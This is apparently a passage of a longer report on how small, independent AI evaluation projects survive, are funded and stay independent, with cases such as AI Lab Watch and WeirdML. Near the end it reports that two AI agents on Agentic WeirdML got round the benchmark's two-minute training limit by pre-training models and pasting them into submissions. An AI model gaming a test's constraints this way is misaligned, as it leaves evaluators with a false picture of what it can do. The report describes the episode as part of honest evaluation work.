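Among 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 34% had a truck factor of one and another 31% had a truck factor of two. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of short installation recipes and 2 without them. Contributed test items could similarly make an evaluation look less dependent on a few people than it is.

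Avelino and colleagues also asked the developers whether losing the people identified would cause trouble. The developers agreed at least partly in 53% of the projects where they gave a clear answer. Most of those who disagreed thought that others could take over. A change history leaves out much of what a successor would need, such as the passwords, a way to pay the API bill and the reasons a borderline answer counts as a failure.

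### How many projects recover

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 57% of which depended on a single key developer (a "truck factor" of one). Developers counted as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest change. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once, and 59% of these losses came in the first two years of development.

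Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered because somebody new took on a major share of the work. One new person was enough in 86% of the recoveries. Recoveries usually happened early, with 64% in the first year and 23% in the second.

These figures probably overstate a small project's prospects. The sample included only popular projects with at least two years of activity and excluded any openly labelled as unmaintained. A departure also counts only if somebody else keeps working on the project. A solo evaluation is likely to end when its sole contributor stops and nobody else changes anything. The contributor's last change is then also the project's last change, so the project would never count as abandoned.

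Developers sometimes return after a long absence, though. According to *Myth* (2024), every core developer in an earlier study of 18 open-source projects took at least one break, 45% stopped contributing for at least a year, and those who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

Evaluation projects have some advantages over other software. The projects that recovered tended to be smaller and younger than those that did not, with a median of 384 changes compared with 694. A harness for single questions is small enough for a newcomer to rewrite. Published results also remain readable when nobody maintains the code.

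A solo evaluation is probably less likely to find a successor than a popular software library. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had helped to revive a project, 53% of those who gave a reason said they had been using the software. Some had needed a bug fixed in their own products. People who only read a leaderboard don't run the harness, so they have no such reason to repair it. Unlike the maintainer of an ordinary library, a successor would also have to write new items and pay for new runs.

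### What can go wrong

A maintainer who takes a job usually has a few weeks to put the project in order. If the job is at an AI developer, an obvious employer for someone good at testing models, the maintainer can't continue as an independent evaluator even in the evenings. The operator of the reliability panels has planned for such an offer and would rely on the project's written documentation after leaving.

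A maintainer who loses interest may never set a date to stop. Updates become less frequent, and readers can't tell whether the project has paused or ended. Illness can stop the work suddenly. Running out of money is less abrupt, because the maintainer can stop the paid runs and keep the old records online.

The damage is worse if only the maintainer can get into the accounts, because nobody else can correct an error, renew the web address or even post a notice that the project has stopped. If the private test items were stored only on one laptop, nobody can run the same test on a new model, so the old scores can't be compared with those of newer models.

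A project can also go wrong while its maintainer is healthy and working hard. One person decides what to test, how to grade it and which results matter, and a mistake in any of these can last for years if nobody else checks.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. It scored AI companies on their safety practices and did not test models, so it had no API bill and no test items to become outdated. He described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me", although a friend had done most of the web development.

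He planned to keep the site up to date, but was waiting for feedback before deciding whether to keep spending most of his time on it or mostly drop it. He was also looking for an institution to host it. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said that a version designed to attract attention would need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to produce such a version soon.

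No issue of the site's newsletter appeared between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025. On 26 May, Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with a new one. He had redone the content from scratch, and Lightcone, which runs the web forum LessWrong, had designed the site. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he also introduced a second website, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, and said he expected to add a lot to it in June.

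The new scorecard covered seven companies. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored their planning for dangerous capabilities at 26% for Google DeepMind, 14% for Anthropic, 1% for Microsoft and 0% for the other four. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and stood by the words more than the numbers. When a reader commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He may be right, but with only one scorer, readers couldn't tell whether another informed person would have given DeepMind 26% or 10%.

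Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, about four months after the relaunch and less than a year and a half after the original launch. In a homepage notice, he wrote that he was no longer maintaining it and might return or hand it to someone else, but he gave no reason. The last newsletter issue, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), does not mention that he was stopping. In 2026 he listed AI Lab Watch as past work and research on priorities for philanthropy as his current work. It is unclear whether the new work drew him away or he had already decided to stop.

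Without the notice, readers might have mistaken old scores for current ones, since the newsletter directory Reletter still labeled *AI Lab Watch* "Active" nine months after its last issue.

An organisation, the Future of Life Institute, publishes a similar scorecard. In December 2025 it graded eight companies and gave few marks above a C (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Readers can therefore still compare companies, but this separate index does not continue Stein-Perlman's record.

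### Independence and the single rater

The operator of the reliability panels presents working alone as a strength, describing the team as "one person, on purpose" because the numbers are worth nothing without independence. The argument has some merit. A person with no staff has no payroll to meet and can risk annoying a developer that an evaluation company might need as a client. There is also no manager to tone down a result before publication.

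Most of that benefit comes from not depending on developers' money and goodwill, and a team can be independent in the same way. A solo project is easier to end, because one job offer to the person running it can be enough, while a team of three would lose one member. Independence from developers also doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

Only one human rater currently checks the reliability panels' results, a weakness the operator acknowledges. Even a careful rater can distort a failure rate considerably:

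observed rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly failed

If the rater correctly judges 95% of the failures and 95% of the good answers, a true failure rate of 10% appears as 14%, and a true rate of 1% appears as 5.9%. More runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The ranking of the models may still be correct if the errors affect them all equally, but a rater who dislikes one model's style will probably fail it more often. Hiding the models' names during rating takes almost no effort and removes some of this bias.

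The operator plans to recruit one or two volunteer raters and publish agreement rates for each judge model. A high rate can be misleading when failures are rare. Two raters who each fail 10% of the answers at random will agree on 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 90% of the answers, kappa would be only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At a minute per answer, a volunteer could rate a random sample of 200 of the panel's 1,190 records in under three and a half hours. Raters who learned the rules from the same person may still share that person's mistakes, so the operator should also publish the instructions and the disputed answers.

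### Sharing the work with other people

To continue after its maintainer leaves, a project needs a co-maintainer who knows how to run the tests and has access to everything needed to run them. A volunteer who only rates answers can't take over. If each of two maintainers has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is one in 25. The gain is smaller when the two share an employer or a grant, because they may leave together.

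The most likely successor is someone who has already helped with the project. In 52% of the recovered projects that Avelino and colleagues studied, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left. The reliability panels have at least one candidate, a physician who maintains a medical AI benchmark. In July the physician contributed a code change and endorsed the project's standard for changing graders.

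Of the 27 surveyed developers who answered a question about obstacles, seven mentioned lack of time and five mentioned lack of access to the main repository, in some cases because the maintainers had disappeared. Funding can give developers more time, but a solo maintainer can give a trusted second person administrator rights in a few minutes at no cost.

A host institution can hold the accounts, pay small bills and appoint a new maintainer. But it may want a say in what the project publishes, and it can also become inactive. The Point Cloud Library, software for processing 3D scans, had six key developers and support from a nonprofit. All six had left by mid-2015, and the nonprofit's website and social media accounts had been inactive since 2014.

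A written handover is cheaper. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers what would reduce the harm from losing key people, they mentioned documentation 36 times and an active community 15 times. These are opinions, and the survey did not compare projects with good and bad documentation. But Homebrew Cask, one project that had lost its main author, reported that good documentation helped, as did having people who were ready to explain the rules to newcomers.

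To take over an evaluation, a successor needs the code, the exact model versions and settings, examples of how the rater settled borderline answers, the location of the private items and a list of the bills. The private items and passwords should go to someone trustworthy and stay out of the public repository. The successor can open new API accounts, so there is no need to pass on the old keys.

The reliability project's public records and code make a good archive, but running the next panel would also require new items, a paid account and a rater. A maintainer can test a handover by asking someone else to run a small panel from the instructions alone and fixing whatever goes wrong.

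### AI agents as labour

AI agents could do some of the work that one person has no time for. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design an evaluation. Each of nine agents got three hours, $100 to run its own model and $100 to try out drafts. Each had to produce at least 100 questions on coding, office work and reasoning, with automatic graders. The researchers then froze each test, spent up to $120 running it on 13 models, and checked whether it put pairs of models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks did. The three budgets total $320, which many individuals could afford.

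The best tests agreed with the benchmarks on about 75% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the ceiling was 91% because the benchmarks disagree among themselves. A much simpler method came close, at 68%. The researchers set quotas for 16 public sources, and a program drew 120 questions at random within them. On the same set of models, only four of the eight agent-designed tests with complete results ranked models better than this random sample, although seven reproduced the benchmarks' scores more closely. Money for the ninth agent's test ran out before it had covered all the models.

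The agents found and fixed faults in their drafts. One corrected wrong numerical answers, and another added harder problems when models were scoring near the maximum. But some finished tests still cut off models' answers before they were complete. In the test that ranked models best, the ranking depended almost entirely on six of the 20 office-work questions. Each agent made only one attempt, so the differences between them may be partly due to luck.

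Zhang and colleagues could measure success because established benchmarks already existed. A new test of a neglected behaviour has no such benchmark to match, so a person still has to decide whether its items measure the right thing. Ria describes a similar division of labour in *AI regulation map*, a project that scores AI governance in 196 countries. Ria, a software engineer, began the map as a course project and returned to it after leaving it untouched for a time. An automated pipeline now updates it every month, but Ria has no experience in policy and most wants feedback on the scoring.

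Code written by an agent can also make the truck factor misleading, an issue that *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates. The operator of the reliability panels builds the tests with AI agents, under published rules. A change history usually credits such code to the person who submitted it, even if that person doesn't understand it. A project with an estimated truck factor of one may therefore have nobody who can repair it without an agent's help.

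Other people's agents also create work for maintainers. Jazzband was a volunteer group that maintained Python software together. Every member could change the code directly, which made its projects less dependent on any one person. Jannis Leidel, who announced its closure, blamed the volume of AI-generated contributions for making open membership unsafe (quoted in Willison, 2026). By Leidel's account, only one in ten such contributions meets a project's standards. If each takes 15 minutes to check, a maintainer spends two and a half hours checking contributions for every usable one.

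A solo project can limit this burden by accepting code only from approved contributors, as Inspect Evals does. But it will then turn away some of the occasional helpers who are most likely to take over when its maintainer leaves.

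## Where the money comes from and what it does to independence

A maintainer who keeps a project running needs money for living costs as well as API use. The reliability panels and the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation both had budgets posted on Manifund and still needed donors in August 2026. The amounts requested were similar, but the budgets divided them very differently.

| Budget line | Reliability panels | Safe AI for Humanity Foundation |
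|---|---|---|
| API use | $600 | $9,000 |
| Working time | $10,500 | $4,500 |
| Publication | none | $1,500 |
| Total | $11,100 | $15,000 |

Labour makes up 95% of the panels' budget because the runs are cheap and the upkeep is continuous. In the Manifund appeal, the operator describes the $100 monthly API budget as ten times what a panel has cost, which implies about $10 for 1,190 records, or less than a cent each. The extra money is for judge models and retries, which cost the operator more than the panels themselves. The other $1,750 a month pays for the time spent writing new items, reading every failure and publishing the results.

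The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation plans to test 8 to 12 frontier models with long conversations and tasks that use tools, which are the expensive kinds of run. Its $9,000 is $750 to $1,125 per model. The benchmark would cover five areas, including jailbreaks and whether an agent lets people shut it down, so an even split leaves $150 to $225 per area for each model. At $5.60 each, the cost of a long agentic run in the earlier example, this buys about 27 to 40 runs. If none of them failed, that would rule out only failure rates above roughly 7% to 11%. The same money would buy many more short runs.

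Both budgets probably leave out a lot of unpaid work. If the panthe operator worked full time, $1,750 a month would come to about $11 an hour. At $50 an hour, it would buy 35 hours a month. At that rate, the foundation's $4,500 would buy 90 hours for analysis, calibrating the scoring rubrics, publication and code maintenance. The foundation also wants to check its scores against human experts' judgement, but its budget has no separate line for paying them.

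In another appeal on Manifund, probably from late 2025, a former equity trader asked for $10,000 to $15,000, all of it for API credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The trader was living on past trading profits and asked for no pay. Labour makes up 95% of one of the three budgets, 30% of another and 0% of this one, partly because the tests differ and partly because only some people can afford to work unpaid. A successor without savings would need a salary, so continuing the trader's project would cost much more than its budget suggests.

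Neither the panels nor the foundation's benchmark is known to have received the money it sought. Donors on Manifund pledge money and get it back if a project misses its funding minimum or Manifund does not approve the project. The panels' operator set the minimum at $1,500, enough for one more panel, and had also applied for $10,000 from a small programme called Leo's alignment microgrants. The foundation was waiting to hear from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

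### What each source of money buys

Researchers who use personal savings can start immediately, without writing an application, and have no funder who can object to the results. But the savings may not last long. The former trader had left banking only a few weeks before asking for help, and API costs were already limiting the work.

Small donations come with few conditions, but it is hard to sustain a project on them. The $1,900 that the foundation had received would pay for three of the 9,000-run question tests priced earlier, or about 340 long agentic runs. A donor who gave $20 of that has no real influence over the results, but one who gave $1,500 might, because the project could not easily replace the money.

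A small grant funds work for a fixed period, such as six months for the panels. The funder has the most influence before the grant begins and when it comes up for renewal, since applicants tend to propose what they think funders want. The operator of the panels offers two new studies along with the routine monthly tests, perhaps because new research attracts funding more easily than maintenance.

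Large philanthropic grants start far above what these projects need. In a call for evaluation proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Anyone could apply, but the smallest typical grant was 18 times the panels' budget and 13 times the foundation's. A solo tester would have had to propose a much larger project to fit that range.

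AI developers sometimes give evaluators free API credits. Credits could cover at most 5% of the panels' budget but 60% of the foundation's, so they matter most to people who test agents or hold long conversations. New projects have trouble getting them. A benchmark author who posts on Hacker News as ofirpress suggested asking developers for credits, "but usually they'll only agree to that once your benchmark is pretty popular." Another user, who had already asked, called it a chicken-and-egg problem. A benchmark becomes popular partly by covering all the current models, and a new project needs the credits to do that.

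Credits last only as long as the developer keeps granting them, and they can distort coverage even if nobody interferes with the results. A project with free access to one company's models will probably test them more often and at greater length than a rival's. The developer also learns which account belongs to the benchmark, and users in the same discussion worried that a company could give requests from that account special treatment. One recalled that graphics card makers had tuned their software to recognise particular gaming benchmarks.

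One user suggested having a third party run the model, but this doesn't work for a closed model, and it would no longer test the service that customers receive. In reply to the second objection, the user said that an open benchmark might as well take the credits, because nobody can stop a company from cheating when the test runs on its own computers. Evaluators can check for cheating by repeating part of the test through an ordinary account that the developer cannot connect to the project. One commenter said that Artificial Analysis does such "mystery shopper" checks. Repeating a tenth of the $576 evaluation would cost about $58, though such a small sample would reveal only large differences.

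A larger evaluator can pay the API bill instead, as METR did for WeirdML. This removes the direct link with the developer but leaves the maintainer's own time unpaid. The funding lasts only while the larger evaluator finds the results useful, which gives that evaluator some say in what the project tests next. If the larger evaluator gets free tokens from developers, the small project may still depend on them indirectly.

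Paid contracts can cover salaries for months or years, but they give the client the most leverage. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including the development of the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI. Epoch AI tries to keep full editorial control, but a contract can still affect how readers interpret a score. When Open Philanthropy cited o3's 25% score on FrontierMath, it added that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether OpenAI trained on the problems.

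Epoch AI's list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The panels and the foundation together asked for $26,100.

### The funded evaluators

In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about 6,400 times the panels' budget. CNBC (2026) reports that METR's contributions totaled $13.6 million in 2024, so its fundraising has grown quickly. However, commitments are promises, and donors may pay them over several years.

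METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together around a few causes. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for METR's joint work with the research organisation RAND, and about $17 million of that was for METR.

METR, like the panels, needs money mostly for labour. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that METR has to compete with frontier AI companies' salaries because it needs staff who could work at those companies instead. A volunteer-run project doesn't have to match those salaries, but the volunteer gives up a larger income every year they keep it going.

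Vals AI raised its money from investors. On 13 August it announced a $40 million round that valued the company at $400 million, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports the company's claims that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that its team had tripled in six months.

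Investors expect a return, so Vals AI has to keep finding customers. The lead investor, a16z, calls it an "independent scorekeeper" for AI. *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, by another investor, 8VC, says that AI developers use Vals AI's tests to see how their models perform and that other businesses use them to choose a model. Vals AI has a reason to stay on good terms with developers if they provide a large part of its revenue. But if most of the revenue comes from businesses choosing models, it has a strong reason to be accurate, because a customer who buys a bad model on its advice may not return.

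Some budget lines at these organisations are larger than anything a small project could use. In July 2026, Epoch AI received $600,000 for computing alone, 1,000 times what the panels' operator wanted for API use. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Small projects are short of money even though the field now has plenty, which suggests that the problem is partly how the money is distributed. Checking any applicant takes a funder some effort, and a grant of $11,100 may not seem worth it.

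### Whether developers should pay

Evaluators disagree about taking money from the companies they test. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the outcome, accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo defends payment as normal in established industries, at least until a better system exists. Epoch AI argues for charging at least as much as industry consultants because a lower price would subsidise its clients.

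METR takes the opposite view and accepts no funding from AI companies. Barnes wrote in the post that METR was open to money from AI companies' employees, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and it made up less than half of the total. METR now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It still uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives.

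The main objection to developers paying evaluators is that an evaluator may expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result, but it does not remove this concern. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" This matters a great deal to a small organisation that gets most of its income from one developer, and less to one with many other clients.

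A developer still has influence over an evaluator that turns down its money, because the developer controls access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used them. METR took no payment, but after it wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one.

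Both problems arise with developers' recent promises to use embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is paying for the work directly. According to CNBC, Anthropic said there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources." Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds.

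OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

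These terms let Apollo publish unfavorable findings but may prevent it from publishing the evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Evaluators may also find it difficult to talk with staff. CNBC reports that OpenAI had recently fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

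A self-funded tester has no such agreement and can publish every prompt and answer, though only from the public product.

### Philanthropy and the state

Philanthropy separates an evaluator's income from the developer's business, but it can create dependence on a donor. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI discloses amounts, or roughly 96%. That total excludes small gifts and contract income, but losing this donor would probably still hurt Epoch AI more than losing any single client. METR names a much wider range of supporters, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute.

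Donors can also affect how neutral an evaluator looks. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. A critic of that movement may trust a test less because of who paid for it, even if the donor never saw the results. Publishing the data helps more than changing the donor, because readers can then check the work.

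Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who argues for government oversight, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Under Fathom's plan, a government would license independent verification organisations to check whether companies meet safety criteria. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that includes such organisations, the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft.

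Even if the government licenses evaluators, each company might still choose and pay its own. Evaluators could then compete by being lenient, and the government would have to notice and withdraw their licences. Direct government funding would avoid this, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want a strict evaluator either.

Fathom also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 it sponsored SB 813, a California bill that would have created licensed private regulators. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, Fathom hoped to become one of them. The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which more often oppose each other.

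### A pooled fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare with the audit fees of large listed companies.

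An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would need a track record in adversarial testing and strong security, and would use methods from an approved list that could change. The fund would rotate evaluators between companies after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

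Koivula and Tlaie's main example of the danger is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions from consulting for Enron. They argue that breaking the commercial tie between evaluator and client would prevent this, since an evaluator who upset OpenAI could still get its next assignment from the fund.

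Companies contributing to the fund might still all prefer cheap and lenient tests, and a voluntary fund could not easily punish a company that could leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to start the fund, which makes the independence of the nonprofit running it especially important. The fund also could not force developers to provide access. A law requiring both contributions and access would solve more of the problem than pooling alone.

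The formula could also favour developers that rent their computing, since they may have little capital spending of their own and would then contribute much less than rivals that build data centres. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis, although companies may not publish it.

Some critics doubt that better funding for evaluation would achieve much while no law requires companies to act on bad results. They fear that money and talent will go into tests instead of the effort to pass such laws. Others reply that legislators can more easily require outside tests when competent evaluators already exist. The disagreement is partly about what persuades legislators, and more evaluation data won't settle it.

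For small projects, the eligibility rules would matter more than the size of the fund. A person with a laptop is unlikely to meet a strict security standard, and a new test of a neglected behaviour would not yet be on the approved list. The fund could reserve a small share for work on public models, which needs no confidential access. One percent of a $10 million contribution would cover nine budgets the size of the panels'.

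### What self-funding does not prove

People who fund their own evaluations can still have reasons to please or attack a developer. A tester who hopes to work at an AI company might soften a criticism of it, or look for a spectacular failure that will get its attention. The panel operator's promise to return part of the grant after taking such a job protects donors, but readers still can't tell whether the hope of a job affected earlier results.

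Publicity is often the only reward for unpaid work, and dramatic failures attract more of it than careful null results. The operator thinks the project is most likely to fail because "nobody looks." If developers give credits mainly to popular benchmarks, publicity is also worth money. The operator publishes hashes before a test and null results afterwards, which limits the temptation to exaggerate, but readers still depend on the operator's judgement about which behaviours to test.

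A self-funder's savings can create a conflict of interest if they include shares in a chip maker or an AI developer. Epoch AI discloses that its diversified portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks, but few individuals publish their holdings. Apollo can take a staff member with a financial interest off an evaluation, while a one-person project has nobody else to do the work.

Self-funding removes the funder who could withhold the next payment, but the tester still depends on API access, since the vendor can suspend the account that every test runs through. A solo tester can address many of the other threats to independence by publishing a short statement of any credits, relevant shares and job applications to developers. This costs nothing and gives readers more information than the word "independent" does.

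### Audit rules and small projects

In September 2026, the chief executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. Each company chooses whom to work with. OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of meeting the accord. Apollo's part alone needs a team of six for four months, or 24 person-months of work, so a person working alone could not take on a similar assignment.

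California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The signed laws may differ from the earlier versions that legislators analysed, but those versions give a good idea of what an auditor would have to do.

The registry bill, AB 1405, does not obviously favour large firms. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the 2025 version, auditors would have to enrol and pay a fee before doing any audit the law covers, and the fee could not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the information auditors would file, including the kinds of AI system they are qualified to audit, a description of their services in no more than 200 words, and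 a written procedure detailed enough for others to assess. Listing certifications would be optional.

A careful solo tester could produce all of this. The operator of the panels already publishes a protocol and the records behind every figure. *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* also requires documents to support any claim that the auditor's methods are accurate or reliable. A project with open data could supply these more easily than a firm with a secret test.

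Other parts of the bill suit established firms better. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", which may not exist for a new test, such as one of how chatbots respond to delusions. They must also give the audited organisation a report on the scope, results and evidence. That assumes a working relationship with a client, but a self-funded tester usually has none and simply publishes. It could probably continue without enrolling, but its results would not count as a formal audit.

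The second law is harder to judge. By the summer of 2026, legislators had rewritten SB 813 around a new state commission on AI safety standards, as the bill's title shows (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Much will depend on the standards the commission sets. If they require secure facilities or a minimum number of staff, they will in practice exclude small projects. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the federal FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Insurers would probably prefer organisations with long records and enough money to pay for their mistakes.

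Checking the auditors may be a better opportunity for small projects. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have the state publish what auditors file, including their procedures, and give individuals a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A solo tester could compare an auditor's published procedure with the work it describes and, where the model is public, rerun some of the tests for a few hundred dollars.

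## What remains when a project stops or stays small

An evaluation project can leave other people a definition of the behaviour, test items, a harness, graders, evaluation logs, results, null results and a record of mistakes. Some of these last much longer than others. The lifetimes below are rough judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Part | How long it stays useful | What a successor needs |
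|---|---|---|
| Definition of the behaviour | Years | The scoring rules, the reasons behind borderline decisions, a licence |
| Test items | Until models have trained on them or nearly all pass | Exact wording, answers, a licence, a list of who has seen the private ones |
| Harness | Often only months without repairs | Code, software versions, installation guide, a small example that runs |
| Graders | Until the judge model disappears or answers change form | The rule or judge instructions, the judge's version, some human-labelled answers |
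| Evaluation logs | Indefinitely, as history | Prompts, answers, full model names, settings |
| Results | Until the next models arrive, then as history | Date, number of runs, confidence intervals, the logs |
| Null results | As long as people use the tested models | Number of runs and the smallest difference they could have detected |
| Record of mistakes | Years | Dates, the cause, the results affected |

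The definition of what a project measures lasts longest because it doesn't depend on software. Someone could apply Spiral-Bench's list of protective and risky actions to a new model in five years, even if none of its code still worked.

Logs are the hardest part to replace, because no amount of money can buy new answers from a model that its vendor has retired. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of how well AI can check code and scientific work, describes a planned repository in which one command rebuilds four figures and the main table from stored records, without calling a model or using the internet. Those records come from raw model outputs kept in a separate archive. Someone without that archive would have to run the studies again on models whose answers vary. Keeping only a project's scores creates the same problem, since readers can check the arithmetic but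 not the grading.

The same repository will contain a list of claims, including those the evidence does not support, as well as corrections and the full text of independent reviews. Few projects publish this much about their failures, but doing so can save a successor from paying to repeat a failed idea. A null result is useful only if the sample size is reported, because a small test can miss a large difference.

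A successor also needs permission to reuse the project's work. A public repository without a licence lets people read the code but gives them no general right to adapt and republish it. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation plans to use Apache 2.0 and CC BY, two standard licences that allow reuse with credit. But a project can't relicense items it borrowed. Epoch AI warns users of its benchmarking hub that data from outside projects keeps its original licence.

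### WeirdML

WeirdML is the best-documented case of a small evaluation project that larger organisations use. Håvard Ihle, who works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment according to the podcast The Glitchatorio, built it as a personal side project. It tests how well language models write programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems, such as predicting the result of a chess game between beginners or reassembling a picture from shuffled pieces. In each run the model submits up to five programs, receives the accuracy and any error messages after each submission, and is scored on the best one.

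The first version of WeirdML had six tasks. Ihle estimated in the discussion under *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* that he spent the equivalent of two to four full-time weeks on it over about two months. At $50 an hour, that time would have been worth $4,000 to $8,000. He probably spent less than $200 on API use, not counting free credits from Google. He ran the models' programs on his employer's hardware, and guessed that renting it would have cost about as much as the API or a few times more. WeirdML was cheap partly because Ihle already had the skills and could use his employer's machines.

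He expected the API bill to grow tenfold and asked in the post for someone to cover it. According to the *WeirdML* website, METR later paid it, and Epoch AI added WeirdML to its benchmarking hub. The scores also feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

Epoch AI says it prefers outside benchmarks that reflect economically valuable work, have rigorous methods, are well known and are too expensive for it to run itself. It evidently doesn't apply every criterion strictly, because it includes WeirdML, whose puzzles are not everyday business tasks and which costs only a few dollars per run. Epoch AI has less insight into results it did not produce and relies on the benchmarks' creators to check them, so inclusion does not mean that it has audited the results.

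Ihle made the project easy to reuse. When he released a second version with 17 tasks, he moved the first version's results to an archived page, and he offers the scores as a downloadable table. The six original tasks are public examples, but he keeps the details of the new ones private. He also tested models going back to mid-2023, which gave him a record of progress. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is missing because Google no longer offered it through the API.

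In 2026 he reused the 17 tasks for a version in which the model works as an agent, exploring the data and testing its ideas before it submits anything. *Agentic WeirdML* reports average scores of 88.3% for GPT-5.5 and 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two runs cost $179 for GPT-5.5 and $305 for Claude Opus 4.7, together more than twice the original project's entire API bill. A model that matched the best recorded result on every task would average 92.3%, so the benchmark has little room left to separate future models.

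Both agents found an unintended shortcut. A submitted program has two minutes to train a model and make its predictions, but the agents trained models beforehand, converted them to text and pasted the text into their submissions. Opus 4.7 did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. Ihle decided this broke no rule and left the scores unchanged. Since he described the shortcut publicly, a reader who disagrees can discount those results, and a successor can close the loophole.

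WeirdML measures capability, not safety. A commenter on Ihle's first post called it "a capabilities game" that gives developers something new to boast about. Ihle replied that people outside the labs benefit from a clear picture of what the leading models can do. He accepted that the benchmark might encourage capability work and that he had probably tried to make it look impressive.

### A time-horizon analysis without human subjects

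A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a person would need. METR measures horizons partly by paying professionals to do the tasks. Ihle couldn't afford that, so for *WeirdML Time Horizons* he asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 to estimate how long a person would take.

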